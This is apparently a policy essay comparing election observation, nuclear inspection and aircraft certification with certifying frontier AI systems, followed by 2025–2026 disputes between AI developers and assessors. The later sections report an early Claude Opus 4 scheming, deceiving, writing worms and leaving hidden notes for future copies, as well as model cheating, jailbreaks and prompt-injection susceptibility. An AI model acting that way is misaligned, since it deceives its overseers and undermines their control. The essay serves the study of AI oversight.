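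The certificate helped outsiders decide whom to recognise, but it took force to remove Gbagbo. He probably did not refuse to concede for lack of information, since he had a court ruling in his favour and soldiers willing to fight for him. Earlier disclosure might still have helped. Choi withheld the early figures from everyone until he had finished the other two checks, and he explained his methods publicly only on 8 December, whereas Ortega heard the observers' figures privately within hours.

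### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

North Korea had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into force in 1992, requiring it to declare all its nuclear material and giving the agency the right to check the declaration. The IAEA later reported that North Korea had said it separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990.

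Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from separating it. Some of the plutonium from a reactor slowly turns into another element, americium. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since indicates when someone last separated the plutonium. From July 1992 the inspectors found that their measurements did not fit North Korea's declaration, because the plutonium and the waste did not match and the dates suggested more than one round of separation. North Korea might therefore have had undeclared plutonium, although the inspectors could not tell from the samples how much.

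The answer was probably at two places where the inspectors suspected nuclear waste was stored, since separating more plutonium leaves more waste. The IAEA director general, Hans Blix, recalled that one was a building his officials had already visited and the other was a site that the North Koreans had covered and landscaped that autumn. At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November, Blix and his experts discussed the discrepancies with North Korea's atomic energy minister. Blix asked to take samples at both places, including from below ground level in the building, but North Korea refused.

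In February 1993 Blix asked for a special inspection, invoking a power in the agreement that the IAEA had not used before, according to the International Peace Institute (2010). The North Koreans refused that too. On 12 March they announced that they would leave the treaty, which required three months' notice. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that the agency's board declared North Korea in breach of its agreement on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council, which on 11 May called on the country to comply.

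In a document published by the United Nations (1995), North Korea blamed one discrepancy on a calculation error by the agency and another on a solution from an early experiment that had ended up in a waste tank. It also complained that Blix had demanded the special inspection on 9 February, a day after inspectors reached Vienna and before they had begun to recalculate. That complaint deserved an answer, as did North Korea's objection that the agency was relying on satellite pictures from the United States, its enemy. But samples from the two sites could have tested North Korea's explanations. A government may refuse access for reasons other than guilt, such as military secrecy. The agency did not have to decide why North Korea had refused, because its verdict was that North Korea had broken its obligations and that the declaration remained unverified.

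This suggests that if Lark's developer withholds logs that could explain a suspicious result, the certifier should be able to refuse a certificate without proving that the logs contain something bad. The formula for how many declared containers to check would not have helped inspectors in North Korea, because the problem was material that might not have been declared.

On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, American negotiators persuaded North Korea to suspend it. The North Koreans agreed to normal inspections of the seven sites they had declared, but obstructed them into 1994. In October 1994 the two countries reached a deal under which North Korea stopped operating its reactor in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors. The deal put off the question of the two suspected sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

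The samples worked well as evidence, but the mandate failed because the party under inspection had less to lose by leaving the treaty than by complying with it. A voluntary AI scheme has the same weakness if a developer can withdraw after a bad result. The treaty's three-month notice period still helped, because it gave others time to negotiate. An AI scheme could likewise require developers to give notice before leaving and let the certifier finish any examination under way.

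### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 to 2023

In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, the party with the most to lose wanted to keep the certificate. Aviation regulators decide which aircraft may fly in their own airspace, but they usually rely heavily on the regulator in the manufacturer's home country to avoid repeating its work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX in March 2017, after leaving much of the detailed work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Other regulators accepted the result with limited checks of their own.

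A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a faulty sensor had activated MCAS, a program that relied on one sensor at a time and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a repair the design might cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

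China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the European Union and many other countries soon followed. On 12 March the FAA said it saw no basis for doing the same. It grounded the aircraft the next day, citing new evidence that linked the two accidents.

Foreign regulators then wanted to know how the FAA had come to approve the design. The FAA invited nine other authorities, including those of China, Brazil and the EU, to join a review. The reviewers reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to assess it independently. During development, Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and information about these changes was scattered among documents. The changes were much like loosening Lark's filter after the examination. In a settlement with US prosecutors in January 2021,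 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

The EU's regulator, EASA, would not accept the FAA's approval of the repaired MAX as sufficient. It required its own approval of the design changes, its own wider review, an adequate explanation of both crashes, and proper training for crews. Its own pilots also flew the aircraft. The FAA cleared the MAX to return in November 2020, Brazil did so a week later, and Canada and the EU followed in January 2021. China approved the changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume commercial flights until January 2023.

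Boeing could not ignore these reviews, because each regulator could keep the aircraft out of its airspace. Boeing had hundreds of finished aircraft it could not deliver, and it stopped production for several months in 2020. The regulators also made their own judgments. Canada and the EU let pilots silence a distracting false warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and the FAA did not, but all the regulators eventually accepted essentially the same repairs. Their agreement was more convincing than another American assurance would have been.

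Separate reviews also let governments pursue other aims. China's long delay coincided with a trade dispute with the United States, and outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was about safety. A country that refused a foreign AI system for two years would face the same suspicion, especially if it had a competing system. Publishing its reasons would help, since other regulators could then check whether they were technically sound.

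### What research on election observers adds

Drawing on comparisons across elections, Susan Hyde argues in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011) that foreign governments and donors came to assume that a leader who refused observers was planning to cheat. Leaders who did plan to cheat therefore began inviting observers too. Similarly, if insurers and customers treated uncertified AI systems as suspect, careless developers would also apply for certificates. Applying would then be weak evidence of a developer's honesty, though examiners could still catch the developer's mistakes.

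Hyde's evidence that observers change conduct comes partly from Armenia's 2003 presidential election. The observers' organisation assigned them to polling stations almost at random. In the first round, the incumbent's vote share was about 6 percentage points lower at stations that observers visited than at others. He finished just short of the 50 percent he needed to avoid a run-off, so the observers may have caused one. But his supporters could have moved some of their cheating to stations without observers, so the difference may overstate how much fraud the observers prevented. A developer that knows which risks a certifier will examine could similarly shift its effort away from other risks.

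Michael Callen and James Long ran a randomised experiment during Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election. They told the managers of about half of 471 polling centres that researchers would photograph the posted results and compare them with the official figures. The announcement cut the theft of election materials by about 60 percent and votes for politically connected candidates by about 25 percent. The researchers did not have to overturn any results. For AI, the closest equivalent is a check that the released system matches the certified one, announced in advance but carried out at an unpredictable time.

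A critical verdict from observers can also increase violence after an election, according to Inken von Borzyskowski's *The Credibility Challenge* (2019), which combines statistics from many elections with studies of countries including Kenya and Guyana. When observers cast doubt on an election, the losers feel more justified in fighting the result. Technical help with running elections tends to reduce violence by making the result more credible. Observers may be more likely to criticise elections that were heading for violence anyway, and statistical controls can't completely remove this problem. The risk of violence wouldn't justify concealing fraud, but it is a reason to repair weak procedures before the vote, as the observers in Nicaragua did with the ink.

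Public opinion seems harder to change than conduct. For *Monitors and Meddlers* (2022), Sarah Bush and Lauren Prather surveyed people around elections in Tunisia, Georgia and the United States. They gave randomly chosen respondents information about foreign monitors or foreign interference, then asked how much they trusted the election. Information about monitors had little effect on average. It raised trust more among people who thought the monitors were capable and unbiased, but many people didn't think that. Supporters of the losing side trusted elections less than the winners' supporters did. Similarly, an AI certificate would probably reassure people who already trusted the certifier, but people who thought the certifier worked for the industry might not change their minds, however well it had tested the system.

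These studies measure different outcomes, so a failure on one does not cancel a success on another. In Armenia and Afghanistan, outside checks appear to have changed what officials did, whatever the public thought. A certifier may therefore greatly improve how developers behave before it has persuaded many customers. But if it relies on customers to punish developers who defy it, their indifference becomes a serious weakness.

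### How far the comparison holds

The verdicts in these cases concerned different kinds of fact, some of which the parties could check far more easily than others.

| Verdict | What it was about | What could show it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua | Votes already cast | The full official count, within days |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Votes already cast | Some 20,000 tally sheets |
| North Korea | Plutonium already separated | Samples from the waste sites |
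| 737 MAX | How a design would perform in future | Further tests, or crashes |
| A frontier AI system | What the system will do with users and tools that may not exist yet | Further tests, or an incident, perhaps years later |

The difference most weakens the idea that a loser will accept evidence it can check. Ortega's pollster and the UN sampled the same votes and reached the same result. Lark's developer could check a jailbreak in the same way. It could not check a forecast that its system might one day subvert it, and no later count would settle a disagreement about that forecast.

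A certifier of AI systems will also find it harder to earn trust through a record of correct verdicts. Election observers can point to past successes because each quick count can be checked against the official count. If a certifier keeps an AI system off the market, nobody sees what the system would have done, so the developer can keep saying that the refusal was a mistake. Wrong certificates are easier to expose, because a certified system may cause an accident. The certifier's public record will therefore show its wrong certificates but rarely whether its refusals were correct.

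Aviation is the closest parallel, since an aircraft certificate is also a forecast. The FAA predicted 15 accidents for a design that had so far crashed once. But aviation regulators could draw on decades of accident records and agreed engineering standards, which AI certifiers lack. Aircraft also carry flight recorders and the same design flies for many years, whereas a developer may replace a frontier model before a certifier has gathered a useful record of its behaviour. AI certifiers must also account for users who reword requests to make a model's safeguards fail, a kind of deliberate attack that MCAS did not face. The regulators' agreement on the repaired MAX is therefore weak evidence that separate AI certifiers would agree with one another.

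The lessons about procedure apply to AI much better, because they do not depend on what the certifier is measuring. Côte d'Ivoire needed a clear rule about whose decision was final, and so would a dispute between an AI certifier and a court. In AI as in elections, a certifier can settle complaints about the test before anyone knows the result. It can also treat a refusal of access as a failure to meet the standard. That rule may be even more valuable in AI than in nuclear inspection, because a developer can edit or delete a log, whereas plutonium carries physical traces of its age.

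An AI certifier can also give private notice of a verdict, but should do so only if the developer has promised to wait before releasing its system, or if a release gate makes it wait. Ortega used a few hours' notice to prepare his supporters for defeat, but a developer could use that time to release the system.

The 737 MAX also shows the value of letting each relying party decide for itself, but each party needs a way to enforce its decision. A regulator can keep an aircraft out of its airspace. It can order companies in its country not to offer a foreign AI service, but determined users may still reach the service over the internet. If the developer has published the model's weights, there may be no company for the regulator to give an order to.

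None of the four cases is much help in judging a narrow result. Chamorro won by about 14 percentage points and Ouattara by about 8, both far more than the likely error in the counts. The North Korean discrepancy was too large for the inspectors to dismiss, and two aircraft had crashed. A developer whose system gives 11 usable answers when the limit is 10 has a much better argument for disputing the verdict than Gbagbo did. But a certifier can declare a narrow result undecided and run more tests, which an electoral council usually can't do, provided the rules specify in advance how narrow the result must be and whether the developer may release the system in the meantime.

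## How AI developers and governments have met unwelcome assessments

In November 2026, METR calculated that AI progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the company's own warning threshold of 2. The dispute is one of a handful in which the public can see both what an outside assessor found and how the developer replied.

The sample of published reviews is small. METR lists five reviews of company risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and all five concern Anthropic. The sample is also skewed, because a developer can sometimes block publication of an unfavorable review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything. If it had used the veto, outsiders might never have learned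 that the review existed.

Suppose assessors write 20 reviews, half of them unwelcome, and developers block five of the unwelcome ones. The public then sees 15 reviews, only a third of them unwelcome. The developers that allow publication are probably also the most willing to listen, so the published cases are likely to make the industry look more cooperative than it is.

### Anthropic's early warning threshold

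Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of meeting it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that capabilities improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the baseline rate. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself, since progress also depends on things like computing power.

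In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold, though Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) noted that Claude was already writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged. Anthropic thought the leading indicators pointed to a factor below 2. It was also fairly confident that something other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed AI had played a key part in sustaining the faster trends.

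METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. From figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, METR derived an acceleration factor of 1.97. That is below the threshold of 2, but nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 0.03. METR's later estimate for October ranged from 1.3 to 3. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. They disagreed mainly about how confident Anthropic could be, and METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration.

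The two sides also had to decide what counts as a cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. Anthropic's account in August was similar. If something else started the acceleration and AI sustained it, readers of the policy could disagree about whether AI accounts for a substantial part of it. By November, METR put the share due to AI at about 80 percent. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

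McCandlish replied on the day METR published, in the post that ETV Bharat printed, and promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood against its policy. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The policy reasonably allows a decision based on expectations, because the research that produced a model is already over by the time the model's test scores reveal faster progress. The filing was compatible with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, in which Anthropic said it did not think that particular model met the threshold.

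METR may have influenced the decision, but the order of events does not prove it. Anthropic had already warned in a filing on 2 November, three days before METR published, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. But METR had been studying the company's data since August, and Anthropic read the review before publication to redact it. Anthropic also had another reason to be candid, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

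The admission did not require Anthropic to withdraw or delay a model. At this threshold the company plans to record critical AI development activity, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the plans are adequate, because the company's decision rests largely on forecasts for future models, and Anthropic had METR remove such forecasts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

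On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Dima's *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards. These changes are larger than the filing required, but METR's publication cannot have caused the delay, because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, Anthropic had disclosed on 26 October a delay of more than a month. The article also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date. An evaluator with METR's access could probably check that date against internal schedules.

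An earlier disagreement was easier to resolve because Anthropic could satisfy METR simply by improving a document. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion about automated research, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also thought that the survey was too small and that the argument overlooked acceleration short of full automation. But it agreed with the conclusion, because evidence gathered after the model's release, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not automate research in key areas. METR published two versions of its review, one of the report it had received and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

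### Apollo's advice against Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 "either internally or externally", according to Anthropic's system card, as quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*. In Apollo's tests, the model tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, as Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported. Apollo gave this advice because of how often the model schemed and deceived, though Apollo did not think this version was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

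Apollo's advice was not binding, but Anthropic published it and replied that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. Anthropic blamed this largely on the early version's willingness to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that sets up a model's task, which it had not yet corrected when Apollo ran its tests. It also questioned how realistic the tests were, because most of them told the model to pursue some goal at any cost. That objection has some force as to how the model would treat an ordinary customer, but less if someone who wants to misuse the model can write the system prompt.

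In May 2025 Anthropic released a later version. Anthropic itself assessed this version and judged it roughly as prone to strategic deception as existing models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Apollo had advised against releasing a version that customers never received, so Anthropic did not defy it, though Apollo had not approved the released version either. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes criticism of Anthropic for not hiring Apollo again for the final tests. It also includes praise for the system card and the view that companies that admit no risks are far worse. But Anthropic alone decided whether its repair had worked. A rule that whoever finds a serious fault must also test the repair would have closed this gap and the one in the release of GPT-5.5.

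### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government acted on an outside assessment, though not one by a certifier, when it restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells access to its models, had bypassed Fable's safeguards with prompts that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the launch. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched the model off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

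The order was binding, and Anthropic obeyed it while disputing the reason. To support its case, it gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the technique gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but it does not show that the safeguards had worked as intended, since they were supposed to block requests of this type. Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set the safeguards to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the technique had bypassed only this margin.

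Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so settling the dispute inconvenienced customers. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after 19 days off the market.

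The government obtained commitments from Anthropic as well as a repair. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote to the company that it had agreed to work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. An official who cared most about whether the safeguards did what the company had promised might still object, because none of the four criteria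 measures that directly.

OpenAI faced a milder intervention later that month. At the government's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, then released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days after announcing the preview. The UK's AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks "within hours", according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. OpenAI said it had fixed them before the public release, and had made a similar claim about GPT-5.5 in April. The delay gave OpenAI time to make fixes, but a delay does not guarantee that the evaluators who found a flaw will test the fix.

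### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also make outside assessment harder by how it treats its own staff. At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

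The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the letter says Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it for a project between companies. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak wrote separately that the company had told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details.

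OpenAI denied this on 9 October in a statement printed in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but it did not say what the breach was.

Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee whose job is to speak to METR can still tell it something he isn't allowed to share, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule more readily against people who have embarrassed it. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face breach in late August, weeks before the dismissals, but the timing is weak evidence of retaliation. OpenAI also signed a new agreement with METR in November, so it did not stop working with METR in response.

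Whichever account is right, staff who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by writing down what employees may share with assessors and letting its board's safety committee review any dismissal connected with an assessment. The committee could read the confidential evidence without making it public.

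### How they responded, and why

Developers complied most readily when they could repair the fault and keep the product. Anthropic corrected its February report, worked on Opus 4 before releasing it and added a new filter to Fable, keeping the product each time. No developer in these episodes permanently gave up a finished model because an outside assessor objected, so the episodes are little evidence of what a developer would do if it could not repair a fault.

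Developers often disputed an assessment's method but still complied. Anthropic criticised Apollo's prompts and disputed the severity of Amazon's finding, but acted on both assessments. Such a dispute is useful when the developer proposes a test that could prove it wrong. Anthropic did this for Fable by trying the same tasks on weaker models. If those models had failed, the government's case would have been stronger. Anthropic's objection to Apollo's prompts would have been more convincing if Apollo had repeated the tests on the final version with ordinary prompts.

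Some responses made a finding harder to establish or use without disputing it. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report on acceleration had this effect. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of rapid self-improvement who complained that the report "is missing too much". The redactions therefore reduced METR's influence with the readers it most needed to convince.

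Delay can benefit the public or the developer. Two weeks of restricted access to GPT-5.6 protected the public if OpenAI used the time to fix the model. But a developer can also delay an assessor until it has released or replaced its product.

The Belfer Center's count suggests that the most common response may be to do nothing that outsiders can see. For example, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had assessed. OpenAI could publish the model without contradicting METR, because nobody had set a limit on how much cheating was acceptable.

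The five conditions that make acceptance more likely were only partly present:

| Episode | Criteria fixed beforehand | Assessor chosen by both sides | Evidence the losing party could check | Penalty for defiance | Losing was tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's threshold | Yes, by Anthropic, in loose terms | No; Anthropic invited METR | Yes, its own data | None from METR | Yes; no model withdrawn |
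| Apollo on early Opus 4 | No agreed limit on scheming | No; Anthropic engaged Apollo | Yes; its staff saw similar behaviour | None from Apollo | Yes; it could release a later version |
| Amazon's report on Fable 5 | No | No | Yes; it could repeat the technique | Yes, under export controls | Costly, but temporary |
| AISI on GPT-5.6 | No agreed pass mark | No | Yes, if AISI shared the jailbreaks | None from AISI | Yes, after repairs |

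The losing party could check the evidence in almost every case, which may be why the parties mostly argued about how serious the findings were and how to interpret them. Nobody denied that Amazon's technique worked or that early Opus 4 deceived people in tests.

Enforcement made Anthropic comply in the one case where a developer strongly disagreed with the government's decision. That case also had the least clear criteria, so Anthropic's compliance is not evidence that the government was right. In the threshold dispute, the criteria were set in advance, but the company being judged had written them and made the final decision. An outside certifier would have needed a rule for deciding whether an estimate of 1.97, with a wide margin of error, crossed the threshold.

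All of these developers had some reason to keep the assessor's goodwill, or at least the government's. A foreign developer may have neither.

### Assessments between rival states

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on 19 benchmarks and found DeepSeek's weaker in most respects. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives more often.

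DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI did not need the company's permission to test them. Testing published weights avoids many of the disputes over access that arise with closed models, but it gives the developer no say in the choice of tests and no chance to correct a misunderstanding before publication. The evaluation was not binding on DeepSeek, though it could lead customers and public agencies to avoid its products.

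Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the results as proof that American AI was dominant and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Chinese officials were unlikely to see CAISI as neutral after that. Some Americans also criticized the evaluation. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, called it a political attack and pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware. That is a fair reply to people who cited the evaluation as evidence of spying, but it does not address the jailbreak results, because a model can be easy to misuse even if it contains no spyware.

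Some of the findings could persuade a sceptical Chinese reader more easily than others. A laboratory in Beijing could download the same weights, repeat the jailbreak test and count the harmful answers. It would have much more trouble checking the results of the political narratives test, because CAISI had to decide which statements were misleading, and that is part of what the two governments disagree about. A certificate meant for both countries should therefore leave out political content and concentrate on dangers that both fear, such as help with biological weapons.

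Neither government appears to have proposed a certifier that both would accept. The closest proposal came from scientists from China, the United States and other countries, who met in Venice in 2024 and called for an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together. The body would help those authorities develop and audit safety rules, and ensure that states adopted minimum measures such as registering models. Under such a plan, each country could keep its own certifier, and the international body would check whether the national system was adequate. This would require less trust from either side than a single certifier with access to both countries' most capable models, but a government that suspected its rival of protecting a national champion would still want to see some of the test results.

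The two countries could begin with a model whose weights are already public. Each would choose an assessor, both would agree on the harmful requests and the pass mark, and each assessor would run the full test on its own computers. If the counts differed, they could compare individual answers until they found the reason. Neither country would have to reveal a secret model, and a failure would not stop a release, since the model would already be out. This would test whether the two assessors can agree on what they observe. It is much harder to know whether either government would hold back a valuable new model because the assessors agreed.
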